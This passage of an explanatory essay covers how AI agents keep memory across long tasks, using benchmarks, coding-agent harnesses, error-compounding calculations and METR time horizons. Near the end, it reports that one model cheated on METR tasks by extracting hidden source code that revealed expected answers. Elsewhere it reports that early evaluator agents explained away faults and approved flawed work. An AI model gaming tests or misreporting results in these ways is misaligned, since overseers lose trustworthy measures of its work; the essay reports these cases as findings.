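|---|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 6.2% ± 3.8 |
| A notepad that the model edits | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 9.4% ± 3.0 |
| Mem0: extracted facts, ten retrieved at a time | not tested | 20.2% ± 5.9 | not tested |
| ACE: a playbook updated after each question | not tested | 8.6% ± 2.5 | not tested |
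| A coding agent that condenses its conversation | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 14.6% | not tested |

Keeping the full conversation was the best single approach, and it was also cheap. ACE cost $62.80 per run, more than three times as much as the full conversation with the same model. But the full conversation's lead is less general than Asawa and colleagues suggest. Mem0 matched its gain with GPT-5.4, and the notepad did slightly better with Gemini. On the database task, Claude Code had a gain of 43.6%, higher than any system that kept the full conversation.

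The result also depends on the tasks being short. Each has only tens of questions, so the whole history usually fits in the context window and the agent never has to search it. The history of a job that runs for weeks wouldn't fit. The experiment is consistent with the PRO-LONG results on the value of a complete record, but it doesn't test how an agent should search a history too long to read.

Asawa and colleagues describe a common failure in which an agent forms a wrong belief early and keeps it, even after feedback shows that its answers are wrong. Memory did help Claude models on the database task. Anthropic says on a product page, *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, that its latest models save better-organized memories and choose more carefully what to remember, but a well-organized memory can still contain an early mistake.

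### Old knowledge, new knowledge and new tasks

Asawa and colleagues divide the gain into two parts, because a single average doesn't show what kind of learning took place. Stability is the gain on the first question after a change such as the migration, when the agent has had no feedback under the new conditions and can rely only on what it knew before. Plasticity is the gain on later questions, when the agent can also learn from recent answers.

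The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had the highest stability, while the full conversation and Claude Code had the highest plasticity. ACE and the full conversation with GPT-5.4 had almost no stability. They improved while conditions stayed the same but lost most of the benefit at each change. A notepad may do better when conditions change because the model has already turned individual answers into general statements, some of which remain true. It then adapts more slowly, perhaps because the model has to rewrite those statements.

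Agents with fixed weights still face this tension when they keep their knowledge in files. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that external memory moves the problem into retrieval. If an agent saves everything quickly, it learns new facts at once, but duplicates and contradictions make the valid entries harder to find.

AgentCL, a benchmark by Shu and colleagues, measures generalization as well as plasticity and stability. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), it uses controlled sequences of tasks in coding, research and language reasoning, and tests whether an agent can combine what it learned on different tasks. Measuring generalization matters because a memory can do very well on plasticity and stability without it. In Continual-ARC, GLM's program library saved 81% on familiar puzzles and nothing measurable on new ones.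 Such a memory is excellent for an agent that repeats the same tasks, but could be nearly worthless for a project in which every step is a little different.

### Practice at a board game

Earthborne Rangers is a board game in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives with a deck of cards. The research organization Epoch AI chose it for a benchmark because it is obscure, so models are unlikely to have learned to play it well in training. The benchmark covers a part of the game that has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. The agent has the rulebook, plays the game repeatedly, and can keep notes in a folder.

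Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported no sign that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro learned over 30 games. The agents kept making the same tactical mistake. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1 cards per round to damage, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. They therefore got about half as many rounds per day as the expert.

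The agents also explored too little. Players choose a new deck before each game, and the strongest deck can lead to twice as many objectives as the weakest. Only the last few games counted toward the score, so the agents could have used the earlier ones to try different decks, but they mostly returned to a few types.

Poor notes were only part of the problem. The agents also made limited use of good advice, as Qwen did with GLM's programs. When Epoch AI gave them a strategy guide by an experienced player, they completed between 2 and 3.5 more objectives, but their totals were still far below the expert's 20. A later guide with explicit steps helped more.

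Newer models do learn from playing. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives in one version of the test when it had ten games than when it had two. Other frontier models gained two or three. Both conditions are scored on the better of the last two games, so the longer run gets no extra chances at a lucky result. When an outside organization audited the benchmark in July, this difference was indistinguishable from zero or negative.

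GPT-6 Astra made a much larger jump, but mostly because it discovered how to exploit one card that lets a player avoid many of the game's difficulties. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing that researcher's reports, Astra got a perfect score this way on more than half of its attempts. The best of the people Epoch AI recruited for comparison had used the same card. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it wants to measure broader learning than the discovery of one trick.

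These gains can't be credited to notes alone. A single game fills the context window several times, so the model also carries information forward in the summaries that replace its older messages. The agents with only two games also had notes and summaries, so the comparison shows the effect of eight more games of practice but not how the agents would perform without notes.

The auditors found that the agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes instead of strategy, and suggested requiring the agents to reorganize their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers maintaining notes part of what the benchmark should measure. It has observed that more capable models take better notes and learn more. This is consistent with the other results here, but it does not show that better notes cause more learning.

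The improvement has limits so far. Epoch AI also tried runs of 18 games, but the extra practice made little difference, and the company stopped paying for those runs in September. *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026), a benchmark of office work with 19 simulated applications, found that continual learning is still a key challenge for current agent harnesses.

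## Carrying a software project across many sessions

An agent can start a new game of Earthborne Rangers after a bad one, but each session on a software project has to continue from the program the last session left, including its mistakes. Agents have still done some of their longest work on software, partly because they have to remember much less for a codebase than for a game or a household.

The code is itself the state, so an agent in a new session can check whether the program has a search function by opening the files, without relying on its notes. To find out whether search works, it can run a test, a small program that runs part of the code and checks the result. It can run the real program as often as it likes, so it doesn't have to write and backtest a simulator, as it would in ARC-AGI-3. Git, the usual version-control system, keeps every version the agent saves (a commit), so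 the agent can return to the last one that worked. The agent in the two rooms would have the same advantages if it could look into both rooms at any time, try the door in a copy of the building, and go back to an earlier moment after locking itself in.

But the code doesn't show what the last agent planned to do next or which approaches it tried and abandoned, so the next agent needs notes on both.

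### One session of a coding agent

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, compares carrying a project across sessions to staffing it with engineers who work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. In the first session, an initializer agent turns the request into a list of features. It also creates a progress file, a Git repository, and a script that starts the program. In later sessions, a coding agent implements the features one at a time.

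For one web application, the list had more than 200 features, all marked as failing at first. An entry looks roughly like this:

```json
{
  "description": "Search finds an old conversation by its title",
  "steps": ["Create two conversations",
            "Search for the title of the first",
            "Check that only the first appears"],
  "passes": false
}
```

The list is in JSON, a strict data format, because models are less likely to rewrite JSON than prose. The agent may change only the last field. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026) describes the same set of files.

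Suppose the ninth session on a chat application begins. It could go like this:

1. The agent reads the progress file, which says that session 8 added folders and that search comes next. It also reads the latest commits.
2. It opens the feature list and picks search, which is still failing.
3. It starts the program and tries a few basic functions before changing anything. The button for a new chat no longer works, so session 8 must have broken it without noticing. The agent repairs it and commits the repair.
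4. It writes the search function and carries out the three listed steps in a browser.
5. It sets `passes` to true, commits the change, and writes a few lines in the progress file for session 10.

In step 3, the agent finds a false belief before it builds on it. Claude had no such check on its wrong note at Mt. Moon. On a software project, the agent can check almost everything it saves:

| What the agent saves | What the next session learns from it | How the agent can check it |
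|---|---|---|
| Code | What the program does now | Run it |
| Git history | What changed, and when | Compare the versions |
| Feature list | What remains to be done | Carry out the steps |
| Progress file | What the last session did and planned | Compare it with the code and the history |
| Failed approaches | What not to try again | Try them again |

The last row is the exception, since the only check costs as much as the mistake did.

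### A C compiler from nearly 2,000 sessions

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, describes a much larger project. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write one for the C language from scratch, without internet access. The work took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can compile Linux for three families of processors. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

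At roughly ten tokens per line, the finished compiler is about a million tokens long. An average session took in about the same number, so reading the whole compiler first would have left an agent few tokens for its work. Instead, each agent started in a fresh copy of the system and learned the state of the project from READMEs and progress files, which it was instructed to update often. An agent stuck on a bug would often keep a list of failed approaches and remaining tasks. To claim a task, an agent wrote a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another.

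Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and other feedback. He warns that if the tests are wrong, Claude will solve the wrong problem. The test software printed only a few lines and saved the rest in log files. It put each error on a single line so the agents could find it with grep.

The agents got stuck when they reached Linux, which is one enormous job instead of hundreds of separate tests. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini's solution was to use GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. The test software compiled most of Linux's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler, so different agents could work on different files. If Linux fails to run when the new compiler has handled 64 files, one of which is at fault, an agent can switch half of them back to GCC and see whether the failure disappears. By repeatedly halving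 the set of suspect files, it can find the faulty one in six builds. This is unusually close to the equivalence queries in the automaton experiment, because each failed build leads the agent to a case that its compiler gets wrong, but it requires a finished product to compare against, which few jobs have.

Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones. Carlini added stricter automatic tests to block such changes, but he still couldn't get the agents to overcome several limitations. The programs the compiler produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimizations turned off. Booting Linux on x86 processors requires some 16-bit code that fits in 32 kilobytes, and Claude's version took more than 60, so the compiler calls GCC for that part. Better notes probably wouldn't have helped there, since the agents knew exactly what was wrong. According to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison,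 2026), the compiler expert Chris Lattner was generally impressed by the code and argues that design and stewardship become more important as AI automates implementation.

The project shows that a team of agents can keep a large program coherent over 2,000 sessions, even though the agents remember nothing from other sessions. How much the progress files contributed is unclear, because Carlini didn't repeat the project without them. The choice of model clearly mattered, since Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same project with less success. Opus 4.5 was the first of these to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any large real program.

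### Two applications and an agent that tests them

Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) adds an agent whose only job is to find faults. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the program, and an evaluator clicks through the running program as a user would. The agents communicate through files. Before each stage, the generator writes down what it will build and how to check it, and the evaluator replies until they agree. In one project, they agreed on 27 criteria for the level editor.

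That project started from a one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games. A single agent produced something that looked right, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The three agents produced games that worked, though one level had a wall too high to jump over. Their run took six hours and cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent's, according to First AI Movers' *Harness Design Is Becoming the Real Moat in AI Agents*. Because there was only one run of each kind and the budgets were so different, we can't tell how much the files, the testing or the extra computation each contributed to the better result.

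A second project, a browser-based music production program, took about four hours and $124. The evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. A progress file would probably have listed recording as done.

By then, Anthropic had stopped relying on fresh sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as its context window filled, so the older harness regularly cleared the window and started a new agent from a handoff file. Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this and could work in one continuous session, with automatic summaries of older material. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* cites this case as an example of how a harness's built-in assumptions about a model's weaknesses become outdated as models improve. The need for handoff files is one such assumption, at least for jobs of a few hours.

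### Whether repository instruction files help

Controlled experiments have tested a related kind of file, such as AGENTS.md, that describes a project to coding agents. The harness loads it at the start of a session. More than 60,000 public repositories contain such a file. Developers write some of them, and agents generate others after inspecting the code.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, gave agents real programming tasks with and without such files. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set from popular projects, and 138 from lesser-known projects whose developers had written a file, a set they call CtxBench. Each cell gives the success rate and the average cost per task:

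| Tasks and file | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 mini | Qwen3-30B-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, no file | 59.9%, $1.30 | 56.6%, $0.32 | 47.7%, $0.18 | 31.1%, $0.12 |
| SWE-bench Lite, generated file | 58.7%, $1.51 | 54.4%, $0.43 | 47.6%, $0.22 | 32.4%, $0.13 |
| CtxBench, no file | 73.2%, $1.15 | 65.2%, $0.38 | 54.3%, $0.18 | 45.7%, $0.13 |
| CtxBench, generated file | 65.2%, $1.33 | 68.1%, $0.57 | 50.7%, $0.20 | 47.1%, $0.15 |
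| CtxBench, developers' file | 70.3%, $1.30 | 68.1%, $0.54 | 55.8%, $0.19 | 53.6%, $0.15 |

Neither generated files nor developers' files changed the success rate significantly. Generated files lowered it by an average of 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and about 2 points on CtxBench, while developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. Costs rose by about a fifth. The agents did follow the files. For example, they used the package tool uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But descriptions of how the code was organized didn't help them reach the relevant files in fewer steps.

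The files seem to have contained information the agents could easily find anyway. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all other documentation from the repositories, generated files raised the success rate by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' own files. That test didn't include Claude Code.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no clear effect in 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with one. Codex passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. Putting the information in a wiki that the agents could consult didn't help. The sample is far too small to rule out a modest benefit, since detecting a difference of ten points would take an estimated 120 to 200 tasks. In the near misses that Khatri examined, the agents had chosen the wrong design or made a mistake in the code, which more information about the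 repository would not have prevented.

A warning in the file for a project called opshin, that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, did seem to save time. With the warning, Claude ran the full suite 2.44 times per run on average, compared with 3.67 times without it, and a run took 2,066 seconds instead of 2,689. These results come from only five tasks, but they make sense because the warning gives the agent a prediction about the result of an action that it can't easily get by reading the code.

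Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, also found a saving. On 124 small changes, Codex's median running time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds with the file, and its median output by 17%. However, its median total token use hardly changed, and they didn't measure whether the code was correct. Whether these files make agents more or less efficient seems to depend on the tasks and on what one measures.

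*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested saved history instead of instructions. Across 176 matched settings with four models, shortening old context helped mainly by keeping runs from overflowing the context window. Giving agents a way to recover the removed material didn't raise accuracy, and they rarely used it. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, PRO-LONG's searchable log helped a great deal. This is probably because a game board shows only its current state, so an agent that loses its log loses the evidence for the rules, whereas a coding agent can reread the file or rerun the command.

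These experiments all use single tasks, so they provide little evidence about progress files, which are meant to connect sessions. Unlike a description of the folders, a list showing that 130 of 200 features are still to do doesn't just repeat what the agent can easily find in the repository.

### New tools and old experience

A coding agent's own tools change too. Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarnessBench*, tested whether stored experience still helps as a harness gains tools, and separately as it gains skills, meaning written procedures. The tasks come from EnterpriseOps-Gym, a set of office workflows, and Agents' Last Exam, a more varied set. At each stage, the agents could learn from practice tasks before the test. With GPT-5 as the model, the pass rates were:

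| What the agent keeps | New tools, office (454 tasks) | New tools, varied (63 tasks) | New skills, office (148 tasks) | New skills, varied (68 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.2% | 12.2% | 18.9% | 8.3% |
| Raw records of past attempts | 33.0% | 7.9% | 21.6% | 7.4% |
| ReasoningBank: lessons from past attempts | 36.9% | 11.1% | 20.9% | 8.3% |
| MemToolAgent: structured memories | 38.6% | 10.1% | about 20% | 6.9% |
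| GEPA: rewritten instructions | 31.9% | 11.1% | 24.1% | 7.4% |

Every method in the table helped with the office workflows. None helped with the varied tasks, but the differences there are small. The largest, between 12.2% and 7.9%, is fewer than three tasks out of 63.

Ke and colleagues' own control gives little support to their suggestion that experience from an earlier harness can become outdated and mislead the agent. MemToolAgent passed 37.9% of the office tasks when it had all the tools from the start, about the same as when the tools arrived in stages. The benchmark only adds tools and skills, so a lesson about an old tool remains true even if a new tool would do the job better. Xu and colleagues set a much harder test of outdated memory when they reversed the priority setting without warning.

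Even agents with no stored experience did worse on earlier tasks as the harness grew, by 12.1% when it gained tools and 13.8% when it gained skills, although they still had everything they needed. Many of the skills also went unused, and the systems based on GPT-5 invoked almost none. Codex with the newer GPT-5.5 invoked 82% when given only the relevant skills, so some of these problems may already be smaller. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* project page recommends rechecking stored lessons whenever the harness changes, much as the coding agent checks the program at the start of a session.

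### Work without tests

A coding agent without tests would still have the code and its history. It could read what the program is supposed to do, but it would have no easy way to check whether the program does it. The single agent that built the game maker was in roughly this position, and it delivered games that nobody could play. A `"passes": true` entry in a feature list would be an unchecked note, like "Mt. Moon is done."

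A second model can replace some of the missing tests, but it needs careful instruction. Anthropic's first evaluators found real faults, then explained them away and approved the work. They also couldn't check how the production program's music sounded, because Claude can't hear. Even good tests leave gaps. The C compiler passes 99% of its tests but still can't build every program.

Some other fields can share the advantages of software. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) recommends combining saved memory with a test oracle for scientific computing that runs over several days. A test oracle is a trusted source of right answers, like GCC in the compiler project.

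Office work is harder than software work because part of the state isn't in any file. A customer may have agreed to a new price by phone, or a manager may have changed her mind without telling anyone. An agent can reread the customer database, but the database may be wrong, and no test will fail if it is. The agent also can't undo a paid invoice by restoring an earlier version.

The codebase of a one-agent project stays the same between sessions, but an agent in a warehouse has the same problem as the household robot in WorldLines. It has to go and look to learn the current state of things, and other people keep changing them. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely and decide for themselves when to act. Such an agent's notes about a warehouse would go out of date even while it did nothing. It could correct them with a stock count, but someone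 would have to do the counting, and the result would be accurate only until the next order shipped.

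## How errors in saved memory limit the length of a task

A warehouse agent may act on the same stock count many times before anyone recounts the stock. The longer a job runs, the more chances the agent has to make a mistake, and the more later steps an old mistake can spoil.

### Success over n steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, its mistakes on different steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. It then completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99, it completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

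To find the length at which the agent succeeds with some chosen probability s, set pⁿ = s and solve for n:

n = ln s / ln p

For s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this gives −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and calls n the horizon length.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length with 50% success | Length with 80% success |
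|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

The illusion in the paper's title is the slow progress that short tests appear to show. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to the score on a single-step test, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

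Correcting mistakes has the same effect as making fewer of them. If the agent errs on 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of its steps leave an error behind, and the task length it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to about 693. In a software project, the agent can catch errors by running tests. The calculation assumes that the agent can undo the damage, which it can't do after paying an invoice.

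Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Assuming that errors are never corrected is too pessimistic for current agents. Carlini's C compiler took nearly 2,000 sessions. If each session had a 99% chance of success and any failure had ended the project, its chance of finishing would have been about two in a billion.

### One false note, read at every step

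The assumption of independence fails for saved memory. Consider one agent that misreads its notes at random on 1% of steps, and another that reads perfectly but relies at every step on a single note, which has a 1% chance of being false. Both act on wrong information 1% of the time on average. Over tasks of 100 steps, they look very different:

| | Random misreading | One note that may be false |
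|---|---|---|
| Tasks that succeed | 37% | 99% |
| Wrong steps in a failed task, on average | 1.6 | 100 |
| Chance that a second attempt with the same notes succeeds | 37% | 0% |
| Corrections needed in a failed task | One for each wrong step | One |

Correlated errors are therefore not worse on average. They ruin fewer tasks, but those tasks fail completely, and trying again doesn't help. These errors also take much less work to fix. For example, a single review corrected the false location note that had caused Claude's three falls at Mt. Moon.

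As an agent adds notes during a long task, the chance that all of them are true falls. Suppose it writes a note every ten steps and one note in 100 is false. After 2,000 steps it has 200 notes, and the chance that none is false is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. If the agent never corrects its notes, a false one stays in the file for 1,000 steps on average. How soon the agent reviews its notes can matter as much as how many errors it catches. If each review catches nine in ten false notes, a false note lasts about 550 steps on average with a single review halfway through the task, but only about 61 with a review every 100 steps. Those 61 steps are 50 until the next review plus 11 more because reviews miss some errors.

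These numbers are invented, and they are based on the assumption that a reviewer's mistakes are independent of the original ones. If the reviewer is the same model reading the same notes, it may well repeat the original mistake unless it also checks the notes against the interaction log or the environment.

### Models misled by their own answers

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result. If the words are "apple" (12), "chair" (−40) and "river" (7), the correct answers are 12, −28 and −21. The model only has to keep track of a state and apply a rule to it, without planning or outside knowledge.

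Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main test, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake when answering without reasoning first. A constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would give about the same result, but Qwen3-32B started close to 100% and became less accurate as the run went on.

The models had trouble mainly with maintaining state, in this case a running total. They made almost no errors when they only looked up a number or only added two numbers. Keeping a running total was harder, even when the researchers supplied the numbers, and looking up numbers while keeping the total was hardest.

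To test whether the decline came only from longer contexts, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, so it wasn't penalized for inherited errors. Accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect after 100 turns of correct history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

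Telling models to recheck their totals did little to help. Gemma 3 models improved at first but filled their context windows sooner, and reasoning Qwen3 models often made new mistakes during the check. Taking a majority vote among several answers barely helped either. Removing old turns did help, because this task requires only the last total. An agent that needs information from an early turn can remove that turn only if it has saved the information elsewhere.

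Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The models didn't refer back to those answers in their reasoning. This result probably doesn't carry over to false notes in saved memory. A model can ignore its old totals if the words and numbers are still in its context, but an agent usually reads a note because it no longer has the evidence behind it.

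Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The last column applies the formula above to their results:

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Large models that answered without reasoning couldn't manage more than six steps. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones should do better. An agent with Python would also do the addition in code. The experiment is more informative about work that an agent can't do in code, such as keeping track of what a customer has agreed to.

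Something like self-conditioning also appears in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues reviewed another team's annotated records of failed agent runs and estimated that 48% of failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, had a cause resembling self-conditioning. In one ALFWorld run, an early memory summary left out which objects the agent had visited and what it had seen there, and so did every later summary. The percentages are rough because the researchers judged each case by hand, and an agent can repeat a mistake for other reasons.

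### When the answer needs the whole history

A memory can also fail by leaving something out. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game in which the player guesses a hidden Pokémon. After each wrong guess, the game compares the guess's attributes with the target's, replying, for example, that the type matches but the target is faster. The player can also use a tool to search for Pokémon with particular attributes. A program plays the game and produces records of 32,000 to 4 million tokens. The model under test then answers questions about these records, including which Pokémon is the target.

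The agent needs every clue to identify the target. If round 3 showed that the target's speed is above 50 and round 90 showed that it is below 80, losing either clue leaves too many candidates. Suppose the answer depends on 20 clues and a memory system finds each one with 95% probability. It finds all 20 only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. This is the same pⁿ formula as before, with n counting clues instead of steps.

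Fang and colleagues tested the open model Qwen3-30B with four memory systems: ordinary retrieval, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS. At most history lengths, the model did better with the plain history in its context than with any of these systems. MemoryOS was slightly better than the plain history at 32,000 tokens but fell behind as the history grew. These systems summarize the history or select parts of it, which works for a question about one past event but not for a deduction that needs every clue.

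Accuracy depends more on how much text a model has to go through to collect the evidence for one answer than on the length of the history. The table gives GPT-4.1's accuracy on histories that were all 128,000 tokens long. In the "many short turns" version, the search tool returned only the Pokémon that met all the conditions. In the other version, it returned a full list for each condition.

| Format | What the question is about | Text needed for an answer | Accuracy |
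|---|---|---|---|
| Many short turns | The game's replies | 2,044 tokens | 47.3% |
| Many short turns | The tool's output | 3,041 tokens | 36.0% |
| Fewer, longer turns | The game's replies | 536 tokens | 68.2% |
| Fewer, longer turns | The tool's output | 11,440 tokens | 25.3% |

Familiar names helped the models a great deal. With the original Pokémon names and attributes, GPT-4.1 identified the target about 30% to 40% of the time at the shorter lengths. When codes such as "Item_84" replaced those names and attributes, nearly every model scored close to zero. The models had apparently been using what they already knew about Pokémon to fill gaps in their tracking.

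The models tested in *AgentLongBench* are fairly old and could not run code. A few lines of Python can find the items common to several lists, and Python made the largest difference to PRO-LONG's agents when they searched their logs. *AgentLongBench* is better evidence against memories that discard clues than against saved memory in general.

### Longer runs that score higher

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that an agent did better when it took more steps, so extra steps do more than add risk. They trained an open model with 106 billion parameters to reproduce research papers, a job that can take 12 hours and produces far more text than fits in the context window. Ordinary training can't use a record that long, so they cut recorded runs into overlapping pieces and put the task and the paper at the start of each piece. The model thus practiced working from its instructions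 and recent history, without the steps in between.

After this training, the average run grew from 115 turns to 733, and the score on PaperBench, a test of reproducing papers, rose from 38.6 to 55.9. Reinforcement learning with gradually longer time limits raised the score to 62.6. Many of the extra turns presumably went into running code and fixing what failed, and PaperBench gives partial credit, so one mistake doesn't forfeit the whole score. Part of the gain may also come from the model not stopping too early, so the result doesn't show that it kept better track of its work.

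### What METR's time horizons measure

The best-known estimates of how long a task agents can complete come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and are in hours rather than steps. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers first estimate how long each task takes a skilled person. For each model, they then fit a curve that relates this time to the model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

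A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can work for two hours. On tasks they complete, agents are usually several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions.

METR published its latest estimates in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year. If the number of steps grew in proportion, the pⁿ formula implies that the rate of uncorrected errors would have to fall to a tenth to keep the same chance of success. An agent could achieve this by catching nine in ten of the errors it now misses.

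But calculating an error rate from a horizon requires knowing the number of steps. If an agent takes 1,000 steps over a 40-hour task and succeeds half the time, the formula implies one fatal error in about 1,400 steps. If the agent takes 5,000 steps, it implies one in about 7,200.

The horizons themselves are also uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set to 228 in January, 31 of the tasks were at least eight hours long, and it had measured human times for only five of those. It considers estimates above 16 hours from that set unreliable. The November update adds much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that other reasonable treatments of the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a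 systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A tenfold increase in human time also doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Cheating can affect the measured task length more than any of this. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a score of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

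METR's data show that repeated attempts at the same task don't fail independently. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. The attempts don't share notes, so a false note can't explain this pattern. Some tasks are beyond a given model no matter how many times it tries.

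METR's results don't isolate the effect of memory, since METR doesn't compare agents with and without saved files. The tasks are self-contained, so a person with no background on the project can do them. METR compares the time horizon to what a new employee could accomplish, and points out that most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with the project. An agent would need saved memory to have that context.

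Estimates based on real work are much lower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees on tasks from Epoch's own work. Missing background knowledge may explain part of the gap, and so may poor judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

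### Can a model with fixed weights learn enough?

The calculations so far assume that a good enough check could catch the errors. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that a model with fixed weights also has a limit that better notes and longer contexts can't remove.

Byrnes distinguishes between keeping track of information and acquiring knowledge, meaning new ways of thinking about a subject that later learning can build on. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, started from random play and became an expert by changing its weights over a very large number of games. A person changes in a similar way over twenty years in a profession, and no set of notebooks would let a 15-year-old do that person's job. A model with frozen weights can use only what its network can compute from the text in its context window. That may match a few steps of learning, but Byrnes sees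 no reason to expect it to match millions. He thinks that if the textbook of a radically new science were placed there, the model could not understand it well enough to criticize and extend it.

He accepts that models can imitate someone who has just spent a month on introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics that their training data already covers. He doesn't conclude that language models can never become superintelligent, and his argument doesn't cover systems that keep training their weights while they work.

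The best reply to Byrnes is that models have already learned things they were never trained on while their weights stayed frozen. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored above 98% on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games this way. An agent can also save what it learns as a program, which may compute things that the network can't compute reliably by itself. Byrnes could answer that the games, though new, are made from familiar parts such as walls, switches and keys, and that their rules would fit on a page, so learning them doesn't require developing a new science.

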